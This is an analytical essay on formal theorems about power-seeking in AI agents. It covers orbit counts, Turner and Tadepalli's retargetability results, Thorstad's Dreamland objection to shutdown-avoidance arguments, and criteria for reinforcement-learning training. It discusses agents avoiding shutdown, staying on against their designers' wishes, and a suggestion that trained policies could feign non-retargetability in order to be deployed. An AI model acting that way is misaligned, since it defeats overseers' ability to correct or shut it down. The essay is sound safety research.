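For the full game, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will leave the first room. Their reward function assigns a number to every possible screen, and the agent aims for the highest-valued screen it can reach at step 1,000. If several screens tie for the highest value, it picks one at random.

They divide the screens reachable at that step into two groups. O_leave contains the screens that can appear only if the agent has left the first room, and O_stay contains all the others. With bars for the number of screens in each group,

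$$n=\left\lfloor\frac{|O_{\text{leave}}|}{|O_{\text{stay}}|}\right\rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If O_stay had 3 screens and O_leave had 11, n would be 3. Three permutations would each swap the three screens in O_stay with a separate set of three in O_leave, leaving two screens, which is too few for a fourth. O_leave therefore contains three copies of O_stay, and the earlier result about agents that break ties at random gives a tendency of three to one.

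Rounding down understates the ratio slightly. If all the rewards are different, each of the 14 reachable screens is the best one equally often, so the actual ratio in this example is 11 to 3. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that fractional ratios hold too, and give 3/2 as an example, but they don't prove it.

There is one more step, because the final screen doesn't always show where the agent has been. The agent could leave the room, come back and wait until step 1,000. One of the doors would then be open, but the agent could also have opened it without going through, so the screen would be the same. Such a screen belongs to O_stay. An agent that ends on a screen in O_stay may therefore have left the room at some point, while an agent that ends on one in O_leave must have done so. Hence

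$$p(\text{stay}\mid\theta)\le p(O_{\text{stay}}\mid\theta),\qquad p(O_{\text{leave}}\mid\theta)\le p(\text{leave}\mid\theta)$$

Moving from the screens to the agent's behaviour can only lower the chance of staying and raise the chance of leaving. The limited form of transitivity in the paper's appendix covers this case, so the tendency towards leaving is at least as strong as the tendency towards screens in O_leave.

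### What the proof takes for granted

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the ratio follows from the two counts, but they don't count the screens or give a value for n. They give what they call a semi-formal argument that O_leave is far larger, because an agent that leaves can reach more combinations of points, more inventories and more rooms, and so combinatorially more screens. The proof in the appendix assumes that step 1,000 is late enough for O_leave to be the larger group. If O_leave were smaller, n would round down to 0 and the result would be trivial.

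The assumption is plausible for a game with many rooms, and the precise value of n probably wouldn't matter much. The kind of reward function is a bigger problem. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a typical reward function of this kind would look like "random noise" to a human. It could assign a high value to a screen with the player on the third rung of the ladder and a low value to the same screen with the player on the fourth. Nobody writes reward functions this way, so an enormous n counts settings that no designer would consider.

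### Four weights instead of a number for every screen

In a more realistic version, the reward depends only on the items in the agent's inventory at the end. The designer chooses four weights, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the agent's reward is

$$R=\alpha_{\text{key}}\,k+\alpha_{\text{sword}}\,s+\alpha_{\text{torch}}\,t+\alpha_{\text{amulet}}\,a$$

where k, s, t and a are the numbers of each item it holds. The permutations now rearrange the four weights, so each orbit has at most 24 members.

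An agent that stays in the first room can end up with one key or with nothing. Turner and Tadepalli assume an agent that leaves has time to end up with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet or nothing. Swapping the weight for keys with each of the other three weights gives three permutations, so n is 3, however many screens the game has.

Suppose the agent can hold only one item at the end and the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1. Keys get the highest weight in 6 of the 24 ways to assign these weights to the items, and in those cases the agent takes the key and stays. In the other 18 it leaves to get something else, which gives the ratio of three to one.

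But agents in this game can hold several items. In a smaller example, Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner that can explore three further rooms. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it explores, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They reason that if the learner stays, keys must have a higher weight than swords, so swapping the two weights will make it leave to get the sword.

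If a key is worth 5 and a sword 2, the learner can earn at most 5 by staying but can earn 7 by leaving. If the values are swapped, it can earn at most 2 by staying and can still earn 7 by leaving. An optimal learner leaves in both cases, and would do so for any two positive weights, because a key and a sword are always worth more than a key alone. No setting makes this learner stay, so the condition for retargetability holds vacuously, as it did for the Pac-Man procedure that always picks fruit.

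The same problem affects the three-to-one result for the whole level. Turner and Tadepalli state it for all weights, including negative ones, but the last line of their proof establishes it only for positive weights. With positive weights and enough time to collect a key and a sword, all 24 arrangements make an optimal agent leave. Three to one is a correct lower bound, since 24 is at least three times 0, but the permutations don't help explain why the agent leaves.

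This makes the prediction stronger, because an optimal agent leaves the room for every choice of positive weights. The random-goals objection doesn't apply, since it doesn't matter how likely each choice is. The prediction does depend on every item having a positive weight, which is a reasonable assumption if the designer wants the agent to collect treasure.

The swap does matter for a less capable learner that can finish with a key or a sword but never both. With 5 for a key and 2 for a sword, it stays in the first room, and after the swap it leaves. Whether a real learning algorithm can leave that room depends on how well it explores.

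### Weights that no swap can help

If all four weights are 0, the orbit has a single member, so no permutation can retarget the learner. Turner and Tadepalli note that a learned policy tends to stay in the first room when it gets no reward signal. An orbit-level tendency has to hold in every orbit, so this one setting would be enough to break it. They avoid the problem in the smaller example by allowing only distinct positive weights.

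Negative weights cause similar trouble. If every item has a negative weight, all the weights stay negative in each of the 24 arrangements, and the best result is to finish with nothing. The idealised agent picks at random among all the screens with an empty inventory. Turner and Tadepalli expect the vast majority of those screens to require leaving, so this agent should usually leave. But a learner with no reason to go anywhere may well stay where it is under all 24 arrangements.

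Turner gives a clearer example on a small grid, where an agent's reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. The agent can go left and finish at (−1, −1) or go right and finish at (1, 1). If the weights are −1 and −2, the left corner is worth 3 and the right corner is worth −3. Swapping the weights changes neither number. The agent goes left in every orbit with two negative weights and right in every orbit with two positive ones. There is therefore no tendency across all orbits, and predicting what the agent will do requires knowing the signs of the weights.

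### What designers actually vary

The reader who raised the point about "natural" utility functions in 2021 was worried about closure under permutation. A set of functions is closed under permutation if every rearrangement of a member is also a member. This is true of the set of all functions from screens to numbers, but not of the set of functions that people would actually write down.

Turner had already listed this assumption as a limitation. He later accepted that it was unrealistic and tried to do without it. He wrote that agents get rewards for eating dots, scoring touchdowns or solving a Rubik's cube, and that most permutations of these objectives are implausible because they are complex and follow no simple rule based on observable features.

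His answer has two parts. The first is to permute the weights of features, such as items, instead of the values of individual states. This can even strengthen the tendency. In another of his grids, an agent can settle on one of two squares to the left or one of three to the right. If every square has its own reward, the odds favor going right by three to two. If reward depends only on the shapes drawn on the squares, and there is a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right, the odds become two to one.

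The other part of the answer is that, for every plausible utility function that favours A, only the particular swaps used in the proof must also give plausible functions. The set of plausible functions need not be closed under all permutations. This is the second of the three conditions in the definition of retargetability, with Θ now containing only plausible parameters. Plausible goals that favour B make the condition easier to meet, while those that favour A make it harder, because each goal that favours A needs plausible swapped versions. Turner thought that people's ways of specifying objectives were expressive enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations.

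In some of his examples the condition needs no checking. He considers an agent that learns to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, he expects the agent to learn to gather it, and therefore to survive. No setting with a positive weight favours dying, so there is nothing to swap. As with the key and the sword, the prediction comes from the sign of the weight. (Turner has since added a warning to this analysis, because it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception.)

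Where swaps do matter, using features gives a weaker tendency but can support a better prediction, because it can reduce k as well as n in the n/k bound. The value of n falls from the ratio of two huge numbers of screens to just 3. But k can be much smaller too, because one designer might easily want keys most and another swords, while almost nobody would swap the rewards of two arbitrary screens. As an invented example, suppose that n is 1,000 for screens, but that each swapped reward function is a million times less likely than the original. Then n/k is 0.001. If n is 3 for items, and each swapped set of weights is at least half as likely as the original, n/k is 1.5, and leaving is the more likely result.

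Closure doesn't determine the value of k. Suppose a designer wants the agent to stay in the first room, and so rewards keys and penalises the other three items. Swapping the weights for keys and swords meets Turner's condition, because it gives a plausible reward function that a designer who wanted swords might choose. But the swap would be a strange mistake for a designer who wanted the agent to stay.

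## A shutdown option split into many states

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, attaching rewards to actions instead of outcomes reversed the count. Thorstad gets a similar reversal by changing only the shutdown option. He returns to the robot with two rooms and an off switch, and replaces its single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The robot can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

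If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room. The 2021 theorem that implied the robot would tend to avoid shutdown now implies that it will tend to enter Dreamland. Under most distributions over reward functions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left and at least as often as going right.

Dreamland doesn't have to be very big. If the robot can also stay where it is, three states are enough to contain a copy of the right room, which has an entrance and two further spots. Dreamland needs a few more states to outweigh both rooms together, because the theorem compares it with one room at a time. Suppose each reward function assigns 1 to one state and 0 to all the others. A far-sighted robot enters a room if the 1 is on any of the four spots beyond the entrances, and enters Dreamland if the 1 is on any Dreamland state. The ratio in favor of Dreamland is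 therefore five to four if it has five states, and 100 to one if it has 400.

The arithmetic is simpler with final outcomes only. Suppose an agent can reach two outcomes by surviving and one by shutting down, and no two utilities are equal. Survival is best in two thirds of the ways to arrange the utilities among the outcomes, as at Pac-Man's junction. If a designer splits shutdown into four outcomes that the agent can choose between, making six in all, survival is best in only a third of the arrangements, even though the survival outcomes haven't changed. With *s* survival outcomes and *m* shutdown outcomes, survival is best in *s*/(*s* + *m*) of the arrangements.

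### Thorstad's dilemma

Thorstad uses the example to test what he calls threat durability. To show that AI systems pose a serious existential risk, one has to describe a route to catastrophe and show that nobody can easily close it off.

Thorstad thinks Dreamland leaves Turner and his co-authors with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can easily fix the problem by teaching their agents about it. Agents that nobody could persuade to shut down would enter Dreamland and count sheep instead. Alternatively, they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If a thousand similar states count for little more than one, we can infer little from shutdown being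 a single state. The argument would then have to address how agents actually evaluate states, and he thinks most of the formal results would no longer help.

The first option is worse for designers than it sounds. Suppose the six outcomes are equally likely to be an agent's favourite. Two thirds of the agents go to Dreamland on their first day and do no work, so the company retrains them until they stop going there. Every agent it keeps now prefers some outcome outside Dreamland, and so has a reason to resist being sent there later. This reply seems strong, but it relies on an added premise about likely goals, that companies select for agents that prefer work to Dreamland.

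### What counts as a separate state

By mid-2021, Turner had answered a related objection in the post *MDPs are not subjective* (an MDP is a Markov decision process). The objection was that someone could always claim that a dead end in the state diagram is really a million states that look alike to us. Optimal agents would then tend to go there, so the theorems would depend on how we choose to describe the world.

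Turner had once believed this. He came to think that the states are determined by how the game works and how engineers encode the agent's inputs, such as the set of possible Pac-Man screens, and its available actions. The claim that the red ghost's game-over screen is really 5 googolplex states is therefore a checkable claim about the encoding, and it is false. Turner accepts that if the screen were that many states, and reward functions could assign them different rewards, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

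This answers someone who only redescribes shutdown, and it needs no premise about which goals are likely. But a designer who builds Dreamland adds new states. If the agent's encoding distinguishes them, they are separate states by Turner's own test, and Turner has to accept the count that favours entering them.

A reader of the forum version, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, thought the subjective choice had only moved to the encoding. If Pac-Man's only states were the start, the ghost and "live happily ever after", turning right would no longer count as power-seeking. The reader suspected that the need for good performance rules out such a crude encoding, and that reasonable encodings mostly lead to the same conclusions. Turner replied that an agent's encoding is an empirical matter. To make a prediction, he would consider the environment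 and the encodings that engineers might use. For each encoding, he would then consider the reward functions he would expect the engineers to assign, which requires a prior over goals.

Another reader proposed adding a log of all the agent's past actions to the state. The log affects nothing else, but with it, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The state diagram becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every state, and if the states' rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same power. The reader found it absurd that a log could make power-seeking disappear. In a deterministic world where one can work out the past from the present, a complete description of the present already contains something close to such a log.

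Turner agreed that most goals over these enlarged states favour no particular action, as with rewards for whole sequences of button presses in *Montezuma's Revenge*. He still expected power-seeking in practice, because the goals people might give an agent are "very structured" rather than random preferences over action histories. The reader wanted to weight each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, which would give simple functions more weight. Both suggestions are reasonable, and both replace equal weighting of goals with a view about which goals are likely.

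### Differences that an agent cares about

One could also treat outcomes as distinct only if an agent might care about the difference. Adding states to Dreamland doesn't make an agent want them. For example, an agent that wants diamonds would value 10,000 ways of counting sheep equally.

To see how much this matters, suppose that with probability *q* an agent values all the shutdown outcomes exactly alike, so that they amount to one outcome. Otherwise, it values each of them independently. With two survival outcomes and four shutdown outcomes, the chance that survival is best is

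$$q\cdot\frac{2}{3}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1+q}{3}$$

Survival is the likelier result only if *q* is above one half. Making Dreamland bigger has a limited effect, because the chance of survival never falls below 2*q*/3. If *q* is 0.9, even an enormous Dreamland only reduces it from 67 to 60 per cent. The fix is therefore weak if most agents see the new states as interchangeable, but *q* depends on the goals that agents are likely to have, and no theorem about permutations gives its value.

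If an agent also values all the survival outcomes alike, there are in effect only two outcomes, and the odds of survival are even. To show that agents would still tend to choose survival, one has to argue that they care more about differences between the things they could do while running than about differences within Dreamland. That is another assumption about goals, though a plausible one, since people mostly build AI systems to affect the world outside the machine.

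Entering Dreamland is also no better than staying out if the agent can count the same sheep outside and doesn't care where it counts them. This parallels Tarsney's argument about survival.

A defender of the original theorem could reply that real shutdown isn't much like Dreamland. The world can go on in many ways after a machine is off, and the machine might have cared which one came about, but it can no longer choose. Suppose shutdown leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, survival lets the machine choose between two others, and the six outcomes have utilities from 1 to 6 in some order. Shutdown is best in 20 per cent of the arrangements, survival in 73 per cent, and the rest are ties. Survival does even better than it did against a single shutdown outcome, because the average of four utilities seldom exceeds the higher of the other two.

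Splitting shutdown into many states favours it only if the agent can choose between those states, which an ordinary off switch doesn't allow. This reply keeps the equal weights and adds no premise about which goals are likely. It defends the count for ordinary shutdown, but not for a Dreamland that somebody has actually built.

### Keynes and the colour of a book

Philosophers have long known that the principle of indifference has a similar problem. The principle gives possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them, so its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. John Maynard Keynes illustrated this in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) with a book whose colour we don't know. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red has a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, so do black and blue. But these three colours exclude one another, so their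 probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Orbit counts alone do not produce this contradiction. Survival is best in two thirds of the arrangements of three outcomes and in one third of the arrangements of six, and both counts are correct. The contradiction appears only when someone gives equal weight to the arrangements on each list and treats the resulting fractions as probabilities for the same agent. Anyone who gives equal weight to all the neural networks that training might produce also has to decide how to divide them up.

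Keynes's remedy was not to apply the principle of indifference to alternatives that we know can be split into further alternatives of the same form. Turner's appeal to the encoding is similar, because it splits outcomes only where the agent's inputs differ. This gives a definite list of outcomes, but outcomes that can't be split further aren't necessarily equally likely to be the one an agent values most.

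With a prior over goals, the n/k bound shows why splitting shutdown into many states need not change how likely it is. Suppose each possible utility function gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest, and that the two survival outcomes and shutdown each have a probability of 1/3 of getting the 1. Now split shutdown into four. If the split adds no information about the agent's goals, each piece has a probability of 1/12. The four pieces contain two copies of the pair of survival outcomes, so n is 2. But swapping a survival outcome that gets the 1 with a piece of shutdown produces a utility function only a quarter as likely as the original, so k is 4. The bound therefore makes shutdown at least half as likely as survival, which matches their original probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

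### More options but no copy

Even when everyone agrees on the list of outcomes, the side with more options need not win. Turner has given a counterexample with three outcomes. Set A contains one option, which leads to the first outcome for certain. Set B contains two options that can lead only to the other outcomes:

$$A=\{(1,\,0,\,0)\},\qquad B=\{(0,\,0.3,\,0.7),\ (0,\,0.7,\,0.3)\}$$

B is twice as large as A but contains no copy of A, because relabelling cannot turn a certainty into a gamble. Suppose the utilities are 10, 8 and 0 and the agent maximizes expected utility.

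| First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Value of A | Best value in B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5.6 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5.6 | A |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9.4 | B |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 9.4 | B |

A wins in four of the six arrangements. If the middle utility is 5 instead of 8, B wins the third and fourth rows, and so wins four to two overall. The result changes when the middle utility passes 7, so neither side wins most arrangements in every orbit. The rule that agents favour the side with more options is therefore only a rough summary of the theorem.

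### Symmetries that nearly hold

Turner appeals to common sense for his view that the tendency to stay alive would survive a little irregular randomness. The theorems support it only partly. Their proofs allow departures from symmetry that favour B, since a swapped set only has to be at least as likely as the original, but departures that favour A can make the proofs fail.

Suppose that, in the counterexample, each option in B now leads to its intended outcome 99 per cent of the time and to the other outcome in B 1 per cent of the time. Let the utilities be 10, 9.95 and 0. When A has the middle utility, the best option in B is worth 9.9, so A is again the better choice in four of the six arrangements. An error of 1 per cent is enough to destroy the orbit-level tendency, and any smaller error is also enough if the middle utility is close enough to 10.

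On average, however, the error hardly matters. If the three utilities are independent uniform draws and the chance of a slip is ε, A is best with probability (1 + ε)/3. That is 33.3 per cent with no slips, 33.7 per cent when ε is 0.01, and 43.3 per cent in Turner's original example, where ε is 0.3.

For agents that maximize expected utility, one can also prove a weaker form of the theorem that tolerates errors, although it isn't in Turner's papers. Suppose B contains n copies of A that would become exact if one moved at most a share δ of the probability in each lottery. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. In every orbit,

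$$|O_B|\;\ge\;n\,\left|\{u\in O_A:\ A\text{ beats }B\text{ by more than }3\delta R\}\right|$$

Moving a share δ of the probability changes an expected utility by at most δR. At most three such errors add up in each step of the original proof that compares expected utilities. A utility function that favours A by more than 3δR therefore still has n distinct permuted versions that favour B.

This supports Turner's intuition for agents with clear preferences between A and B, but it guarantees nothing for near ties. How common near ties are depends on the agents' goals. For example, an agent that mainly wants to avoid one bad outcome and is almost indifferent between the others has utilities much like 10, 9.95 and 0.

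## Reinforcement learners, from three-action Q-learning to Go-Explore

Maximizers, satisficers and the other rules considered so far act directly on a utility function. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, training turns it into a policy by trial and error, and the policy then acts. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. Whether their theorem covers a training process therefore depends on how changing the rewards changes the policy that training produces.

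### Turner's criterion for training

Turner gave a condition for this in his forum post about satisficers. Let p(X | u) be the probability that training on the reward function u produces a policy that ends up in the set X, averaged over the random elements of training. Suppose B contains n copies of A, produced by the permutations φ₁, …, φₙ. The criterion is that

$$p(A\mid u)\;\le\;p(\phi_i\cdot A\mid \phi_i\cdot u)\quad\text{for every reward function }u\text{ and every }i$$

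After someone permutes the rewards, training must be at least as likely to reach the copy as it was to reach the original. For example, if Pac-Man's trainers swap the rewards for death and the cherry, training must reach the cherry at least as often as it used to reach death. Turner concludes that if this condition holds, training has an orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B.

The condition is an inequality, so training doesn't have to respond to the swap with perfect symmetry. Turner's simplest example is an agent in the physics simulator MuJoCo whose reward is its x-coordinate. If the trainers reward the y-coordinate instead, he expects the trained policies to change direction to match almost exactly. He also thinks training can need less symmetry than planning does. If an environment is symmetrical for the first 50 steps and the agent never trains beyond them, asymmetries after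 step 50 can't affect what it learns.

For n above 1, the criterion as he states it isn't quite enough. Suppose Pac-Man can also end up circling the maze in the six arrangements from Turner and Tadepalli's example of coinciding permutations. In the three deadly arrangements, training leads to death 40 per cent of the time and to each fruit 5 per cent. In the other three, it leads to each fruit 40 per cent of the time and never to death. This meets the criterion for two permutations, but the orbit splits three to three. The 2022 paper fixes this by also requiring that the swap for one copy doesn't make any other copy less likely. The original criterion is enough if the copies don't overlap and every trained agent ends up in either A or B.

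### Three actions and 100 steps

Turner worked through one learner small enough to solve exactly. The learner can go up, right or down, and each action leads to a different state, after which the environment resets. It uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's reward and updates that estimate after each try. Here, the reward just received replaces the old estimate. At each step, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it tries one of the other two. All the estimates start at −100, and training lasts 100 steps.

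Suppose going down pays 1 and the other two actions pay 0. The learner picks its first action at random, so two times in three it starts with one that pays nothing. The estimate for that action rises from −100 to 0, which makes it look better than anything untried. From then on, the learner can discover "down" only by exploring, which happens with probability ε/2 at each step. The chance that it never does is

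$$\frac{2}{3}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{99}$$

With ε at 0.1, this is about 0.42 per cent. The trained policy goes down 99.6 per cent of the time, up about 0.2 per cent, and right about 0.2 per cent.

These figures don't depend on which action is rewarded. If the trainers move the reward to "up", the 99.6 per cent figure applies to "up" instead, so the criterion holds exactly. With "down" as A and the other two actions as B, n is 2, and two of the three possible reward placements produce policies that nearly always choose an action in B. Turner was excited about this because it is a formal result about a training process that involves chance, not about an ideal agent.

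The learner can meet the criterion without learning well. After 10 steps instead of 100, it misses the rewarded action 42 per cent of the time, but it still meets the criterion because its misses are split evenly between the other two actions, whichever action is rewarded. A learner fails the criterion when it is more likely to miss some outcomes than others.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for the five opening actions in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and observes its reward. Here each arm always gives the same reward. One arm is in A and four are in B. After T trials, the learner settles on the best arm with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T, which is 92 per cent for 100 trials with ε at 0.1. This is reliable enough that the four swaps used for an agent that knows the rewards in advance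 also work here, so n is again 4.

### A trillion actions

Turner's variant of the Q-learning example has a trillion actions. Two lead to the right-hand state, and the rest are split evenly between the upper and lower states. If only the right-hand state gives reward, a learner with ε = 0.1 has about a one in 46 billion chance of finding it in 100 steps, and would need about 3.5 trillion steps for an even chance. Turner points out that Q-learning on a finite problem reaches an optimal policy in the limit, so the ordinary theorems apply there, but training that stops earlier is not guaranteed to produce an optimal policy.

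The swap between "down" and "right" now fails the criterion, but the two-to-one count still holds. When only the right-hand state gives reward, the learner almost never receives it and ends up going up or down with equal probability. B contains "up" and the nearly unreachable "right", so it leads A by about two in a hundred billion, and this counts as a full win. The averages are more informative. B's average chance over the three reward functions drops from two thirds to one half. The count is also fragile, because moving a thousand of the trillion actions from "up" to "down" gives A the lead under two of the three reward functions.

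The n/k bound can include this kind of loss, although the extension isn't in Turner's papers. As before, let each permuted reward function be at least 1/k as likely as the original. Suppose also that, after the i-th permutation, training reaches the copy at least 1/cᵢ times as often as it reached the original. If the copies don't overlap, the overall chances satisfy

$$P(B)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{c_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{c_n}\right)P(A)$$

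The proof is the same as before, with one more factor. In the trillion-action example with equally likely reward functions, k is 1. For the swap with "up", c is 1. For the swap with "right", c is enormous, so that swap adds almost nothing. The proof therefore guarantees only that B is about as likely as A, which matches the average of one half.

The number k depends on who writes the reward function, and the numbers cᵢ depend on how training uses it. Even if all reward functions in an orbit are equally likely, we can't conclude that B is the more likely result without knowing something about the cᵢ.

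Turner and Tadepalli have a conjecture that would help with limited training. They expect that if a procedure approaches a limit as it runs longer, and the limit has an orbit-level tendency, then under "rather mild conditions" the procedure itself has the tendency after some finite time. The conditions would have to exclude ties, since a limit that is indifferent between A and B has the tendency trivially, while the procedure might slightly favour A at every finite time. The finite time could also be far longer than anyone would train, as the example of the trillion actions shows.

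### DQN and Go-Explore

The same problem appears in the full game of *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN (deep Q-network) is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. Turner and Tadepalli argue that no choice of item weights can retarget DQN out of the first room. They didn't train it with different weights, but cite a published result in which plain DQN scored zero, which means it never picked up the first key. If only items bring rewards, a learner that never gets an item gets no reward, whatever the items are worth, so its training is the same for all weights. Their argument seems right, at least for learners with a similar amount of training.

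Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to places it has already reached and explores onwards from there. It had already solved the game when they wrote. They say it is "probably" also good at exploring when rewarded for items, and is therefore more retargetable. This is a judgement, as they report no runs with permuted weights. The item weights are also a poor test of retargetability, because an agent that can collect several items has a reason to leave under every positive weighting.

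Another of their examples is a better test. If the agent gets a reward of 1 in the initial state and 0 everywhere else, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If the rewards for the initial state and the final state of the game were swapped, most algorithms in 2022 would still have failed to leave, because they would never have come across the reward. An algorithm that explored enough would learn to finish the game, so the swap would change the outcome.

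Turner and Tadepalli speculate from these cases that algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them from one outcome to another, and that better algorithms will be more retargetable. A useful algorithm, for example, can't be limited to training robots that clean rooms. Turner illustrates the idea with *Minecraft*, although the theorems don't strictly apply to it. Suppose the trainers reward an agent for finishing in one of the regions within a million blocks of its starting point. A weak learner will stay near the start. Most regions are far away, so a strong learner should tend to tame a horse and travel through the Nether, where moving one block covers eight in the ordinary world. Turner predicts that as training improves, agents will converge more on means like these.

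Better algorithms are plausibly more retargetable, but this gives only limited support to the prediction of power-seeking. As an algorithm improves, the numbers cᵢ should fall towards 1 and the bound should return to n/k, but k does not change. If an engineer rewards the agent for staying in the first room, an algorithm as good as Go-Explore should learn to stay there. The more reliably training produces whatever engineers reward, the more the result depends on what they choose to reward, and the random-goals objection is about that choice.

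Better algorithms remove one accidental form of safety. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that it was not yet dangerous to train an agent to complete a task, because reinforcement learners couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. They said the agents lacked the skill, not the incentive. Developers have no reason to preserve that limit. Turner made a related point about quantilizers, that people would probably keep resampling an agent until it did something interesting. Developers would likewise soon replace a learner stuck in the first room, so what matters is how safe the interesting behaviour is.

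### What reward does to a network

The examples so far assume that a successful learner pursues the outcome it was rewarded for. Turner and Tadepalli question this in a footnote about reward and goals, drawing on Turner's 2022 argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The argument applies best to policy-gradient methods, which train a network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. The network needn't receive the reward as an input. The training algorithm uses the reward to calculate how much to strengthen or weaken the tendencies behind the actions the network has just taken.

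The network may therefore learn a tendency that only happened to earn reward in training, and in new situations this tendency may lead it away from reward. (The three-action learner is different because it estimates the reward for each action and picks the highest.) Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He also points out that many arguments for power-seeking assume that agents have goals and optimize them, which may not be obvious.

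This is less damaging to the 2022 theorem than to the 2021 ones, because the training criterion requires only that permuting the rewards has the right effect on where policies end up, not that a policy has reward as its goal. Suppose that in training the cherry is always on the right and the apple on the left. An agent rewarded for cherries learns to go right, and one rewarded for apples learns to go left. If someone then switches the fruits, both agents fetch the wrong one. But swapping the rewards still swaps which fruit the agent fetches, so the criterion still holds for the swap between the two fruits.

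An agent's mistakes in generalising needn't be symmetrical between reward functions. For example, an agent has to pick up keys to open chests, but it can pick up keys without opening chests. So rewarding it for opening chests can train it to collect keys, and rewarding it for collecting keys presumably will too. Swapping the two rewards then leaves its behaviour unchanged. How a network generalises depends on many details like this one, and neither of Turner's papers gives a reason to think that it will generalise equally well from a reward function and its permuted versions.

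When Turner presented the 2022 paper on the forum, he wrote that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the optimization target. He thought the 2022 paper makes the mistake less strongly, partly because it discusses utility functions and learned policies instead of optimal policies, and partly because he had edited it after noticing the problem. He had also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper. By then he considered optimal policies a red herring for alignment, and he thought the 2022 paper, unlike the 2021 paper, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

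That seems a fair description of the theorem, but some of the examples still rely on the old assumption. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* analysis, Turner and Tadepalli reason that if a learner stays in the first room, keys must have a higher weight than swords. This follows only if the trained policy pursues the rewarded items in proportion to their weights.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) instead applies the permutations to the goals an agent might have learned. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that this argument assumes that all goals that fit the training are equally likely.

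### Other ways for the symmetry to fail

Turner didn't expect anyone to derive an exact formula for what a large network learns, because too many factors affect it, including random initialization, changing learning rates and extra rewards for curiosity. He asked instead which factors might make the criterion fail. Uneven exploration is the clearest case, but several others matter too.

The learner's starting estimates can matter even in the bandit problem. Turner and Tadepalli allow any starting estimates, but one step of their proof uses a symmetry between the arms that requires equal ones. Suppose all five arms pay the same, and the arm in A starts with a slightly higher estimate than the others, though still far below the real payment. With ε at 0.01 and random tie-breaking, the learner settles on that arm about 64 per cent of the time after 100 trials. Permuting five equal rewards changes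 nothing, so no permutation can retarget this learner. More exploration solves the problem here, as the figure drops to about 22 per cent with ε at 0.1.

Reward shaping means adding small intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Turner asks whether the shaping would help at least as much with the permuted goals, and often it wouldn't. If a designer adds small rewards for approaching the key and then swaps the final rewards for the key and the sword, the small rewards still guide the learner to the key. To restore the symmetry, the designer would have to write new shaping rewards for a different route. Turner therefore expects the criterion to hold for more reward functions when an algorithm needs less shaping.

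Networks also have inductive biases, meaning they learn some solutions more readily than others that fit the training data equally well. One such bias is the tendency to stay in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* when there is no reward, which favours A. A designer could create the opposite bias with a bonus for seeing new screens. The criterion allows departures from symmetry in that direction, and a large enough bonus makes the agent leave the room whatever the items are worth. In that case the bonus explains the behaviour without any need to count permutations.

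Turner thought the inequality would hold in practice for many reward functions and training setups. He said that he had found only a sufficient condition and hadn't determined when trained policies seek power.

### Testing the criterion

Unlike the prior over goals, the criterion can be tested directly. Turner suggested training agents in simulated environments on a variety of reward functions and checking how easily the training process can be redirected. If it can't be redirected for reasonable objectives, he would conclude that any convergence on power doesn't come from training-level retargetability.

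As of October 2026, no known experiment had permuted rewards in this way and measured what deep networks learn. The number of training runs required may be part of the reason. Distinguishing a 50 per cent chance of some outcome from a 60 per cent chance, by the usual statistical standards, takes nearly 400 runs for each reward function. Covering all 24 arrangements of four item weights would take more than 9,000. A smaller study could compare one reward function with a single swapped version, using many random initializations, and estimate one value of c for a particular algorithm and environment.

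The criterion covers every reward function in a set, and even a large study can sample only a few of them. A simulator also lets an agent try again after each failure, which the real world doesn't, so an agent that seizes power in the real world will do so without having practised it there. Turner suggested in a footnote that trained policies could pretend not to be retargetable so that people would be more willing to deploy one of them.

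## An agent facing a shutdown choice it never met in training

Turner's criterion for training compares the results of different reward functions, but a company usually trains a system on only one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind, keeps the training reward fixed and permutes the goals the agent might have learned from it. They accept the random-goals objection, because training shapes an agent's goals to reflect people's preferences, and ask whether the agent would still tend to avoid shutdown.

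### Goals that fit the training

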